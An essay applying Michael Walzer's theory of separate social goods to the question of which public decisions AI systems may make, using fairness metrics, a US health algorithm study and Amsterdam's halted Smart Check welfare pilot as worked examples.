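# Criteria for deciding which decisions AI may make and which need human judgement

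## The question and the theory of separate social goods

Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets welfare payments, treatment, loans and jobs. Which of these decisions AI may make, and which a person should make, is a question for law, engineering and political philosophy. One philosophical approach starts from distributive justice, the study of how a community should share out the things it values. Its main source is *Spheres of Justice* (1983) by the American political theorist Michael Walzer. He argued that medical care, public office, money, honour and political power are different kinds of good, that they should be distributed for different reasons, and that nobody should be able to use a large holding of one to gain control of the others. Other writers have since applied his theory to algorithms and technology companies,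 hoping it will show where automation should stop.

Suppose a city pays a housing benefit to low-income residents and has bought software that compares each recipient's file with wage, tax and address records to estimate whether the recipient still qualifies. The council has to decide whether the software may stop a payment. People arguing over a case like this tend to treat three separate questions as one.

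One question is which criterion should determine whether a resident gets the benefit. Presumably it is need, as the city's rules define it: income below some line, rent above another, a certain number of children. A second question is who the decider should be, meaning the person or system that applies the criterion to the file. That could be a caseworker, the software, or some combination. A third is who has power over the decider, including who sets the score at which the software stops a payment, who can change that score, and who can switch the software off. Elected councillors, an agency manager or the company that sold the software may hold these powers.

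The answers can vary independently. A caseworker who closes a file because she dislikes the claimant is human but uses the wrong criterion. Software that checks income accurately against the legal limit uses the right criterion, but it might run under a contract that pays the vendor for every claim it closes. A demand to keep a human in the loop addresses only the question of who decides.

### How a good gets its criterion

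Walzer's theory is mostly about the criterion. A social good is anything that a community values and distributes, and his chapters cover goods from money, office and education to kinship, love and divine grace. In *Walzer and Justice*, Reiner (2025) reconstructs the argument as starting before distribution, when people conceive of a good and create it together. Because they do this together, the good comes to have a meaning that members of the society share. From that meaning, they can understand what the good is for and work out its distributive criterion, which is the reason it should go to one person and not another.

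Goods have different meanings in different societies, so the criteria for distributing them vary with place and time. Walzer's example is bread, which can be the staple food, the body of Christ, the sign of the Sabbath or a way of welcoming a guest. If the gods wanted bread burned, he remarks, it would be unclear whether eating it was still its main use. He uses the example against John Rawls, who based his principles in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) on "primary goods", things that people need whatever their plans. Walzer denies that any such list could guide a distribution, because if a good has no particular meaning, there is no reason to give it to one person over another.

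Walzer holds, for example, that medical care should go to the sick because they are sick, whatever they can pay. Reiner takes the shared understanding behind this claim to be a commitment to health and long life. Walzer can hardly have meant that Americans agreed on public health insurance, since he was writing under Ronald Reagan, when voters kept electing a government committed to cutting welfare spending. But few people now would choose a short and glorious life, as Achilles did. Walzer thinks that a society that values long life in this way has committed itself to treating illness according to need, even if its insurance system does something else. To refute him, an opponent would have to show that Americans do not prize long life, or that prizing it is compatible with selling treatment to the highest bidder. A poll showing that most Americans regard care as a commodity would not be enough.

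The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had imagined a judge called Hercules who decides hard cases by reading the whole legal tradition for its best underlying sense. Replying to Dworkin in The New York Review of Books in 1983, Walzer said he could think of no better way to find these deeper meanings and discover the principles for medical care, office, education or punishment. He conceded that morality is looser than law, with no constitution or binding precedents, but it still has a history, institutions and practices to interpret.

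The criteria differ from good to good. Walzer gives special weight to need, desert and free exchange, according to *spheres of justice 3* (2019), a reader's notes on the book. Need suits medical care, food, safety and basic schooling. It does not suit sailboats, fame or rare books, which people want but do not need. Nor does it suit jobs, because a committee that chose a hospital director by who most needed the salary would be neglecting the staff and patients. Offices should be filled on merit, meaning the qualities the work requires. Commodities go by free exchange, so any outcome that buyers and sellers agree on is acceptable. Honour and punishment depend on desert. Equal citizenship gives everyone a vote and a voice, and further political power goes to those who persuade their fellow citizens.

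Walzer uses "sphere" to mean an area of life seen as having its own good and its own criterion for distributing it. The same reason can be right in one sphere and corrupt in another. Affection is the proper reason for a romantic relationship, but people call it nepotism when it decides who gets a public office.

### Dominance and complex equality

The theory allows inequality within a sphere. A few persuasive politicians may hold most of the political power in a city, and a few clever shopkeepers may have most of the trade. Walzer calls such a concentration monopoly and accepts it, writing, in the passage that *spheres of justice 3* reproduces, "Monopoly is not inappropriate within the spheres". He objects to dominance. A good is dominant when its holders can command many other goods because they hold it, and conversion is the step that turns an advantage in one sphere into an advantage in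 another. Walzer considers money and political power the goods most likely to become dominant.

An egalitarian could attack the monopoly instead and give everyone the same amount of the dominant good. Walzer calls this simple equality and thinks it would not last. If everyone started with the same amount of money, people would trade, save and gamble until the amounts were unequal again. Keeping them equal would require either abolishing buying and selling or constant state intervention, which would make control of the state the main thing people fought over. So Walzer allows inequalities within each sphere and tries to stop an advantage in one from carrying over into others.

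The resulting ideal is complex equality, which Walzer defines to mean that no citizen's standing in one sphere "can be undercut by his standing in some other sphere". If one citizen wins an election and her rival loses, they are unequal in politics, but they are not unequal in general as long as her office does not bring her quicker medical treatment, better schools for her children or business opportunities. Walzer also states the idea as a rule about two goods. As Reiner reports it, having one good is never enough by itself to entitle someone to a different good; the reason has to come from what the second good means. The rule therefore condemns selling places on a kidney transplant waiting list, but not using wealth to buy a yacht.

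The same people might win in every sphere on merit, without converting one good into another. Walzer answers that intelligence, strength, mechanical skill, endurance, memory, psychological insight and compassion are unlikely to collect in the same few people, and that these talents are relevant to equally varied goods. He calls this a democratic wager, a reasonable bet about human beings that he has no measurements to prove. If he is right and the boundaries between spheres hold, nobody needs to add up a person's overall position and compare it with a neighbour's. Before criticising the book in his review for The New York Review of Books, Dworkin described the result as a "relaxed and agreeable vision", in which some citizens own yachts and others lack even a rowboat, but this does not affect their standing.

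Walzer calls crossing the boundaries tyranny, an idea he takes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician and philosopher. Pascal wrote in the *Pensées* that the strong, the handsome, the clever and the devout each rule in their own company and nowhere else. He thought people owe love to charm, fear to strength and belief to learning. He defined tyranny as the wish to get by one means what only another can properly bring, as when a strong man demands belief because he is strong. Walzer echoes Pascal's wording when he writes that to convert one good into another, where the two have no intrinsic connection, "is to invade the sphere where another company of men and women properly rules". Someone can commit tyranny in this sense without being a dictator or being cruel, as an honestly elected mayor does when she telephones the hospital to get her son a bed ahead of the queue.

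Societies defend the boundaries partly by forbidding certain trades, and Walzer compiled a long list of these "blocked exchanges". The summary of his chapter on money in *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019) includes the sale of human beings, votes, officials' decisions, criminal justice, exemptions from military service and jury duty, and prizes such as the Pulitzer. Walzer does not object to commerce itself. He thinks a merchant who panders to his customers does no harm, as long as he does not sell votes, people or dangerously unsafe cars, and has not cornered the wheat in a drought. "The market is a zone of the city, not the whole of the city." The problem, in his view, is that money becomes political power once it brings control over people as well as things. A firm that supplies a city with paper stays within the market zone, but the case is less clear for a firm whose product determines which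 residents can pay their rent.

Walzer extended the argument in his 1984 essay "Liberalism and the Art of Separation". He describes liberalism as "a world of walls", a phrase quoted in The New York Sun's *Between Liberalism and Leftism*. The wall between church and state makes room for religious freedom, the wall between state and university for academic freedom, and the wall between family and public office for careers open to talent. Walzer complained that liberals had built these walls to keep the state out and had paid too little attention to private wealth crossing them. Separation serves equality as well as liberty when success in one institution does not bring success in another.

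Walzer claims only relative autonomy for the spheres, because the same people live in all of them and what happens in one always affects the others. Rich parents pay for tutors, tutoring produces qualifications, and qualifications count as merit when an office falls vacant, so wealth has helped to fill the post although nobody took a bribe. Gifts and inheritance also carry money between market and family, and the people involved mostly approve. Reiner notes that Walzer himself describes the conversion of goods along lines of class, ethnicity and race as "subtle and indirect". Political power is especially hard to confine to its own sphere, because a society also uses it to police every other boundary. The practical test is therefore one of degree. Some influence of wealth on health is unavoidable, but a hospital that admits patients according to their wealth breaches the separation between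 spheres.

### From the criterion to the decider

In the housing benefit example, Walzer's theory implies that the council should award the benefit by need, because it exists to keep people housed, and that a claimant's charm, connections or party membership should count for nothing. It does not follow that a caseworker has to make the decision. The criterion specifies which reasons should count, and a further premise is needed to conclude that a person must decide who is in need.

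Walzer asks which people or institutions have the right standing to distribute a good in a given sphere, but he does not ask whether the distributor has to be human. His theory does cover who should distribute a good. If people understand what a good means, he writes, "we understand how, by whom, and for what reasons it ought to be distributed". But the distributors in the book are people and human institutions: voters, doctors, juries, officials, and the committee looking for a hospital director.

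His rule about x and y could even support using the software. A program that reads only income, rent and household size cannot favour a claimant for having personal connections. The boundaries between spheres have always depended on officials ignoring what they ought to ignore, which they do not do reliably. The theory of separate social goods needs a further argument to show that some decisions should be reserved for people, and there are three candidates.

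The most familiar argument is that AI may apply the criterion badly. For example, if the address file still lists a second adult who has moved out of the household, the software would count two incomes, an error that a caseworker could catch with a telephone call. This argument is empirical, and it supports a human decision only as long as people make fewer or less serious mistakes than the software. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the philosopher James Moor were already disputing in the 1970s whether competence should settle the matter.

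Alternatively, a human decision may be part of the good itself. Honour is the most plausible example. A prize from one's colleagues matters because they have judged the work and chosen to admire it, and a program would not admire anyone just by picking the same winners as they did. Reiner stresses that recognition, for Walzer, has to be freely given, so Walzer's theory already contains at least one good that depends on who gives it. Punishment may be another, if the offender has a claim to answer to fellow citizens. Housing benefit is a harder case, because the claimant mainly wants the money, though she may also think that somebody should look at her circumstances before the city withdraws it. Better software does not weaken this argument where it applies, but it is difficult to show that it applies.

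The third argument starts from the power to decide, which is itself a social good. Whoever controls the software that stops payments has authority over thousands of tenants, and in a democracy that authority should come from equal citizenship and public persuasion. If it passes to a firm because the firm writes good code, technical skill has been converted into political power, in Walzer's sense of conversion. Some writers now count digital expertise as a dominant good alongside money. Of the three arguments, this one stays closest to Walzer's text and has the least to do with machines. It supports control by the right people, which only sometimes requires that a person make the decision. Software that the council owns, understands and can overrule might satisfy it, while human caseworkers whose employer earns a fee for each closed claim would not.

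To test these premises, the council would need to examine error rates, what its residents understand the benefit to be, and its contracts. It would also need different remedies, because using a more accurate model would address the complaint about mistakes but would not reduce a vendor's control over the system.

### Degrees of delegation

"Letting the software decide" can describe three arrangements. In the first, the software only advises. It ranks the files by how likely each recipient is to have lost eligibility, and a caseworker reads the file and decides. In the second, the software decides subject to human review, so a person checks its output either before the decision takes effect or when the claimant appeals. In the third, the software decides alone, and the payment stops without anyone in the agency ever looking at the case. Delegation means giving the system authority to settle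 the decision, so it covers the second and third arrangements but not the first. A reserved decision is one that a rule or practice requires a person to make, whatever an AI system could do, though the person may take any amount of advice from software.

The timing of review matters to someone whose rent is due. A check before the payment stops protects every claimant, including those who would never have complained. If the check comes only on appeal, it protects only those who open the letter, understand it and have the energy to fight, and they have no money in the meantime.

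Each bridge also bears differently on these arrangements. If the concern is mistakes, review may be enough, provided the reviewer can see what the software got wrong. If claimants are entitled to a human decision, review on appeal gives one only to the few who appeal. If the concern is power, even letting software advise can be too much. A caseworker who has only a few minutes for each file, and who must explain every disagreement with the software to her manager, will soon agree with it almost every time. The software then decides in practice, though officially it only advises her, and the people who set its threshold have gained authority over those decisions.

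The council cannot take these matters in any order it likes. It cannot say that the software makes mistakes, for instance, until it knows what a correct decision would be. The steps run as follows:

1. Name the good at stake and the criterion for distributing it.
2. Settle whose understanding of the good counts, since Walzer's critics doubt that a divided society has a single one.
3. Compare AI systems with people at applying the criterion.
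4. Ask whether the people affected have a claim to a human decision, however accurate the software is.
5. Check who gains power when the council hands the decision over.
6. Choose how far to reserve the decision, and check that people really make it.
7. Ask whether the separation still holds when one general-purpose system, such as a language-model assistant, works on housing, health, credit and hiring at once.

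## Name the good at stake and the criterion for distributing it

Wielinga, in *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, turns Walzer's theory into a procedure that the council could use for this first step. The council would identify which social goods an algorithm distributes, the proper criterion for distributing each one, and the spheres that the distributors and recipients represent. If the system is already running, the council would also identify the criterion the algorithm actually implements and compare it with the proper one.

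Wielinga wrote the paper at TU Delft, with funding from a collaboration between the university and UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency. Engineers usually test algorithms for fairness by comparing rates between groups, such as how often the software flags men and how often it flags women. Critics object that these rates leave out the setting, encourage people to reuse a system in places where it is no longer fair, and reduce fairness to arithmetic. In response, Wielinga keeps the rates but thinks a council should work out which goods are at stake before choosing which rates to compare.

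### What a fraud flag distributes

A single flag can distribute several goods at once. Wielinga's example is a fraud-detection algorithm that distributes punishment, emotional harm, suspicion and money. Most of these are burdens, but a community needs reasons for how it distributes burdens too. Rent money is distributed according to need and punishment according to desert, so a claimant who misread a question about her savings may not deserve a fine, even if the city overpaid her. The criterion for suspicion is harder to identify, since nobody needs to be suspected, but the best candidate is probably evidence in the person's own file.

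The same score can therefore be good enough for one purpose but not another. If one in four flagged people turns out to be ineligible, that might justify asking everyone flagged for a recent payslip, but it would not justify stopping their rent money, let alone fining them.

The question about spheres is partly whether the distributor is entitled to distribute the good. Wielinga imagines a government-run algorithm that assigns people romantic partners, which most people would reject however well it matched couples. The question is also who is included in the population being scored. Some authorities have run fraud software only in particular poor neighbourhoods. Such software can use sensible variables and treat everyone it scores alike while richer districts escape scrutiny altogether. The housing benefit has a milder version of this problem because everyone who receives it has a low income.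 The council cannot find out by comparing groups of claimants whether it checks poor tenants harder than, say, the landlords who owe it taxes.

### Comparing groups of claimants

Two common fairness measures show what rates can and cannot capture. A positive result here means a flag, much as a positive medical test means that the test found something, so a false positive is an entitled person whom the software flags. (Wielinga's formulas run the other way, with "positive" meaning "do not flag", though the paper later uses "false positive" for a wrongful flag.)

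Demographic parity holds when the software flags the same share of each group. Writing P for probability and a vertical bar for "given", the condition for groups A and B is:

P(flag | A) = P(flag | B)

Equalized odds takes account of whether the flags are right. The software must flag the same share of ineligible people in both groups, and also the same share of entitled people:

P(flag | ineligible, A) = P(flag | ineligible, B)

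P(flag | entitled, A) = P(flag | entitled, B)

Suppose the city has 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 are ineligible. The software flags 160 of those 200, along with 490 people who are entitled to the benefit. The claimants fall into two groups of 5,000.

| | All claimants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Ineligible | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Ineligible and flagged | 160 | 130 | 30 |
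| Entitled but flagged | 490 | 195 | 295 |
| Total flags | 650 | 325 | 325 |
| Share of entitled people flagged | 5.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Share of flagged people who are entitled | 75% | 60% | 91% |

About three in four of this system's flags are wrong, though a vendor could truthfully say that it catches 80% of ineligible claimants and leaves 95% of entitled claimants alone. Entitled claimants outnumber ineligible ones 49 to 1, so among 10,000 claimants the system wrongly flags 490 people and correctly flags 160.

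Demographic parity holds because each group gets 325 flags. But an entitled person in group B is about one and a half times as likely to be flagged as an entitled person in group A. Group A has three times as many ineligible people, so with the same number of flags in each group, more of group B's flags go to entitled people. Equalized odds also fails for ineligible people, since the software flags 87% of them in group A and 60% in group B.

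The council could try to buy software with the same overall performance and equal rates, catching 80% of the ineligible and wrongly flagging 5% of the entitled in both groups. It would then flag 7.25% of group A and 5.75% of group B, so demographic parity would fail. When the groups contain different shares of ineligible people, any software can satisfy both measures only if it flags entitled and ineligible people equally often, which would make it useless.

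### Why need puts wrongful flags first

Wielinga assumes that social security should go to people according to need, leaving aside disagreement over criteria. This rules out discrimination. It also means the system should make few wrongful flags in total, whichever group they fall on, because withholding something from a person who needs it is a very serious harm. Neither measure captures this. If the system cannot meet every demand of fairness, reducing wrongful flags comes first. Among the statistical measures, Wielinga settles on equal error rates for wrongful flags as the best approximation for needed goods, which in the example means comparing 4.0% with 6.0%.

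Equality between groups is not enough. If the council flagged half of all claimants at random, it would satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds on average, but it would also flag about 4,900 entitled people. A system that never flags anyone makes no wrongful flags, but it catches no ineligible people either. The council can use Wielinga's argument to decide which error is worse, but not how much worse. Suppose a stricter threshold would cut wrongful flags from 490 to 200 and catch 120 ineligible people instead of 160. The council would spare 290 entitled people but keep paying 40 more who do not qualify. If flags stop payments, claimants' need is a strong reason to accept that trade, though a council with a fixed budget would also have to consider whether the 40 payments were leaving other poor tenants without help.

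Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, also think that demographic parity is a poor fit for goods that should go to those who need them. They consider an employment agency that allocates training places by predicting who will still be unemployed in six months. If discrimination makes women more likely than men to stay unemployed, women need more of the places, and a model that has to predict unemployment for equal shares of women and men would hide this. They want the model to describe the world accurately and moral judgements to be made in the rule that says what people with a given prediction should receive. For a similar reason, Wielinga separates the proper criterion from the one the algorithm implements.

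Kuppler and colleagues disagree with Wielinga about errors. They argue that nobody needs or deserves a higher risk of a wrong prediction than anyone else, and they object that equalized odds lets the risk differ between people with different true outcomes. The housing software misclassifies 5% of entitled people and 20% of ineligible people, so by their standard it treats the ineligible unfairly. That seems mistaken here, because an ineligible claimant whom the software misses keeps receiving money, while an entitled claimant whom it flags may lose her home. Wielinga's argument allows for this difference and theirs does not, at least where the error itself determines who goes without.

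### Stopping a payment or opening a file

The weight wrongful flags should carry depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag stops payment automatically, 490 entitled households go without rent money until somebody corrects the mistake. The software is then distributing the benefit itself, and the criterion is need.

If a flag only opens a file, the payments continue. Caseworkers read 650 files, 490 of them unnecessarily, and some claimants have to find documents or answer intrusive questions. At this point, the software mainly distributes suspicion and inconvenience. The council could reasonably tolerate more wrongful flags than in the first case, provided the later checks catch them. It might also have reason to return to demographic parity.

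In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) uses Walzer's spheres of justice to argue that a fairness measure that suits one setting may not suit another. A test for voters would be wrong even if everyone had an equal chance to take it, because votes should not depend on talent or effort. For jobs and insurance, he thinks equality of opportunity may be the right measure. In airport security, even if base rates differ between groups, it may matter to social solidarity that officers do not examine one group more than the others.

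As with airport searches, residents of group A might resent always being the ones the city investigates, even if a benefit check only opens a file and the city could show that more of them were ineligible. But if the city opened equal numbers of files on each group, entitled people in group B would have a higher risk of a pointless investigation. The city would have to choose between equal scrutiny of the groups and equal protection for entitled individuals. This choice does not arise in Wielinga's worked example, which treats social security as the only good that an unemployment benefit algorithm distributes, although the paper says earlier that fraud detection also distributes suspicion.

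### A health algorithm that measured spending

Software can also apply a wrong criterion that nobody chose. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and other staff. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined its scores for patients at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile.

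The programme was for people with great medical need, but the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so their lower costs looked like better health. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Working with the manufacturer, they tried a new prediction target that combined cost with measures of health, which reduced the bias by 84%.

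In Wielinga's terms, the good was extra care and its proper criterion was need, but the algorithm used expected spending. An audit that checked only how accurately the algorithm predicted spending could have passed it. The University of Notre Dame's *Tech Ethics Animated*, a teaching script that discusses the case, treats the result as an example of Walzer's tyranny and asks why a winner in the economic sphere should also win in medicine. It suggests testing whether an allocation in one sphere uses data from another.

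That test is too blunt. Income belongs to the sphere of money, but the housing software has to use it because a tenant's need for help with rent depends partly on income. Using medical bills as health data let differences in access to care affect the decision about who would get more of it. The council should ask what each piece of data stands for and whether it measures that equally well for everyone.

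The problem has persisted since the original study. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) write in *Reweighting is not Harmless* that models of health outcomes often rely on stand-ins such as spending, treatment records and diagnostic codes, all of which can reflect unequal access to care. For example, models of postpartum depression rated non-Hispanic white mothers at higher risk than mothers from ethnic and racial minorities, probably because doctors screen and treat minority mothers less often. Replacing spending with diagnoses can bring the target closer to need, but it still misses people no doctor has examined.

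### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid mistakes of this kind when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained versions of the model and results from the city. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the statistical audit.

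Ordinarily, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home. According to a city policy adviser, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the files it flagged. The city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

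A flag from Smart Check opened a file. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee checks each flag, a second employee investigates if necessary, and a third makes the final decision. But an investigation can delay the first payment, as the Pulitzer Center notes. For an applicant with no other income, that delay may have the same effect as withholding the money once her rent is due.

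The city took unusual care. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect, limited it to 15 characteristics, and left out gender, nationality, age, and postcodes that might stand in for ethnicity. It carried out data protection and human rights assessments and planned to train staff not to rely too heavily on the score. It paid the consulting firm Deloitte for advice. It also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do before replacing a human process.

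It had less control over the criterion that the model learned. The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations to estimate whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted its staff had applied subjectively. The model therefore rated applications by their resemblance to files that earlier officials had judged worth investigating. That criterion differs from need and may also differ from legal eligibility. If those officials had been too suspicious of one group, the model could reproduce their mistake.

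The audit's figures for the first version show how much the choice of measure matters.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged people | 39.6% | 33.3% |

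Among flagged applicants, the model was wrong about a larger share of Dutch people than non-Dutch people. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the other three measures. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly. It rejected the comparison among flagged people as too concerned with efficiency.

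This choice put the harm to wrongly flagged people first, as Wielinga recommends, but it used a different denominator. Someone with nothing wrong in her application wants to know how likely she is to be investigated anyway. On that measure, a non-Dutch applicant faced 1.7 times the risk of a Dutch applicant, while the ratio was 1.3 on the city's measure. The measures differ because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in these data than of the Dutch applicants were not worth investigating. In the housing example, the two measures nearly agree because almost everyone is entitled.

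The city then tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, which means counting some past cases more and others less until group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. In the housing example, 2% of all claimants are ineligible, so each group of 5,000 would have 100 ineligible people if group made no difference. Group A has 150, so each would get a weight of 100/150, or about 0.67. Group B has 50, so each would get a weight of 2 and count three times as much in training as an ineligible person in A. Amsterdam did the equivalent for applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities, and in a test on earlier applications the gap in wrongful flags almost closed. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

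In the 2023 live pilot, the model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also changed direction. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports and Pulitzer Center agree on the main results but differ on how the pilot worked. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, while Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

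Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the actual welfare population. A higher threshold could have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but reweighting may have contributed. In 3,000 simulated datasets, Ionescu and colleagues found that reweighting can make two groups look more equal by making predictions worse for one of them. When a minority group had the higher rate of illness, the share of its cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, which accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness. Overall accuracy barely changed, so an ordinary performance check would not have revealed the problem. However, a missed illness and a missed welfare error harm different people, and the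 simulations cannot show what happened in Amsterdam.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The project manager had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to doing the screening, although the city had found their process biased against women and Dutch nationals.

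Some critics had objected to the project before any results came in. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to abandon it. The committee wrote that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It objected to how the city distributed suspicion, which a more accurate model would have only partly addressed. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but never apply. If need is the criterion, that is a good question, because a city that checks only for wrongful payments ignores another departure from the criterion that leaves poor people without money.

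### What a list of goods leaves out

Amsterdam's tests concentrated on nationality and gender, and Wielinga acknowledges that the method handles such categories awkwardly. It works well for class, because money, education and political power are social goods. Race, gender, disability, sexual orientation and ethnicity are not goods that a community distributes. By this method, a benefit system that favours men is still unjust, because being a man has no bearing on whether someone needs help with rent. But someone working through the questions could list every good at stake and never think to compare men with women. Walzer discusses the oppression of women under the heading of family relations and has no sphere of gender. Nationality is a partial exception, because he counts membership in a political community as a good.

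A council could make up for this by adding the characteristics that discrimination law protects to its list of comparisons. That would be sensible, but the reason for it would come from outside the theory of social goods.

Wielinga's other reservation is that the list of goods has no natural end. Everyone holds every good to some degree, and even lacking one may be relevant, so the question about recipients could lead to endless comparisons. Wielinga thinks the method needs a further theory to determine which goods matter in a given case. Amsterdam ran into this problem in practice. Its model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting by nationality widened that gap. A spokesperson explained that the city had not looked at whether applicants had children.

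## Settle whose understanding of the good counts

Wielinga's procedure assumes that social security should go to the people who need it, but a city council may not agree on that. One councillor may think housing benefit exists to keep poor tenants housed, while another thinks it should carry taxpayers through a bad year. The first would want the software to consider only income, rent and household size, and the second would want it to count years in work. Walzer takes the criterion from a society's shared understanding of the good. The council therefore needs to know what to do if its residents share no understanding, or share an unjust one.

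### Dworkin's review and Walzer's reply

Ronald Dworkin raised both problems in his 1983 review of *Spheres of Justice* in The New York Review of Books. He took Americans' disagreement about medical care as evidence that they had no shared understanding of it for Walzer to discover. In practice, the state paid for some treatment for poor and elderly people, and most others got what they or their insurers would pay for. Walzer could condemn this mixture only by assuming that medicine must belong entirely to one sphere or another. Dworkin saw no reason to believe in a fixed set of spheres into which every good has to fit.

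Dworkin also objected to letting convention decide what is just. Walzer accepted that a caste society could be just by its own standards if its members really shared the beliefs behind it. Dworkin thought that people who argue about justice want to know whether their conventions are right, and that they cannot learn this from a more careful description of those conventions.

Walzer appealed to Hercules, Dworkin's imaginary judge, to answer the charge that there are no shared meanings. A judge does not conclude that there is no law just because two lawyers disagree about it. Likewise, the council could read the city's benefit rules, old budgets and appeal decisions and conclude that they make most sense as a way of keeping people housed, even if a third of residents would disagree.

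This reply only partly works. Hercules wants an interpretation that fits the record and shows it in its best moral light. When two interpretations fit about equally well, he has to decide which is morally better, and he cannot consult the shared meaning because that is what the lawyers are arguing about. This will happen frequently, because benefit rules are often compromises between political parties. A rule that pays more for each child suggests that the benefit is for need, while a rule that requires two years' residence suggests that claimants have to earn it.

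Reiner thinks critics exaggerate how much agreement Walzer requires. On his reading, Walzer claims that people's understandings of a good come from their own culture, which does not imply that everyone in the culture thinks alike. Walzer himself says that meanings are "always subject to dispute". Some suspect that shared understandings mostly reflect the interests of whoever is in charge. Reiner replies that social critics can hold a society to principles it professes but does not follow, and he thinks political traditions always contain material for egalitarian readings.

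That answer helps less where the principles themselves are bad than where they are better than the practice, because a critic in a thoroughly hierarchical society may find few principles to appeal to. Reiner also calls recent migration a stark test of the theory, since cultural groups in one country may not share goods, meanings or values. Walzer complains that universal theories of justice do not resonate with the particular people they are meant for, and a minority could make the same complaint about a national "shared" meaning. The sociologist Steven Lukes titled his chapter in Reiner's volume "Whatever Happened to Shared Understandings? Do They Survive?"

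Reiner quotes Walzer as saying that when people disagree, justice requires a society to be "faithful to the disagreements", with channels for expressing them, ways of adjudicating them and alternative distributions. The council can use this advice, but it describes a way for people to choose a criterion, whereas Walzer started with a way of finding one.

### Arneson's empty vessel

Richard Arneson (1990), in *Against "Complex Equality"*, grants that, other things being equal, goods should be distributed according to their social meanings, because it is better for institutions to match the moral beliefs of the people they affect and for people to live under rules they would prefer. But he considers both reasons very weak when the beliefs are unreasonable or rest on ignorance. He also thinks the principle "Distribute according to social meanings" has no content of its own, because the meanings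 could be anything.

Arneson gives two examples of the problem. Under feudalism, the accepted meaning of honour and rank allowed lords to dominate their serfs. In Chinese factories, according to research by Andrew Walder that Arneson cites, Communist Party cadres gave scarce consumer goods to workers who supported the party line, and employees did not generally consider this illegitimate. A program that scored workers for loyalty would have applied the local criterion correctly. Arneson thinks abolishing the patronage system would have served equality better.

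Arneson also attacks the link between separate spheres and equality. Walzer bets that the same people will not win in every sphere, and says that if they did, the result would be an inegalitarian society. Arneson says this concession "gives away the game", because a society in which the same people win everywhere on the proper criteria still has complex equality as Walzer defines it. If Walzer still calls that society inegalitarian, he must be relying on an ordinary standard of equality, the kind he claimed to have replaced.

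Walzer could reply that complex equality at least stops people from using one good to rule others. Arneson answers that much domination happens inside a single sphere. Bosses are supposed to have no authority outside the factory, but they can control workers very tightly inside it, and a preacher may tyrannise his own congregation. A welfare office could likewise distribute benefits strictly by need while treating every claimant as a suspect.

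Arneson seems right that keeping the spheres apart does not guarantee equality or prevent domination. But the council can choose a criterion for housing benefit without believing that Walzer's whole society would be equal. The objection about empty meanings is more damaging for the council, because it cannot defend the criterion to a tenant who loses her home just by telling her that most of her neighbours think of the benefit that way.

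### Gabriel's alternative, and a case about school places

Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, starts instead from John Rawls's theory, in which principles of justice apply to the "basic structure", the major institutions that assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) argues that these institutions now consist of people and technology working together. Software helps decide who gets bail, loans, public housing and welfare, so the principles should apply to the software too.

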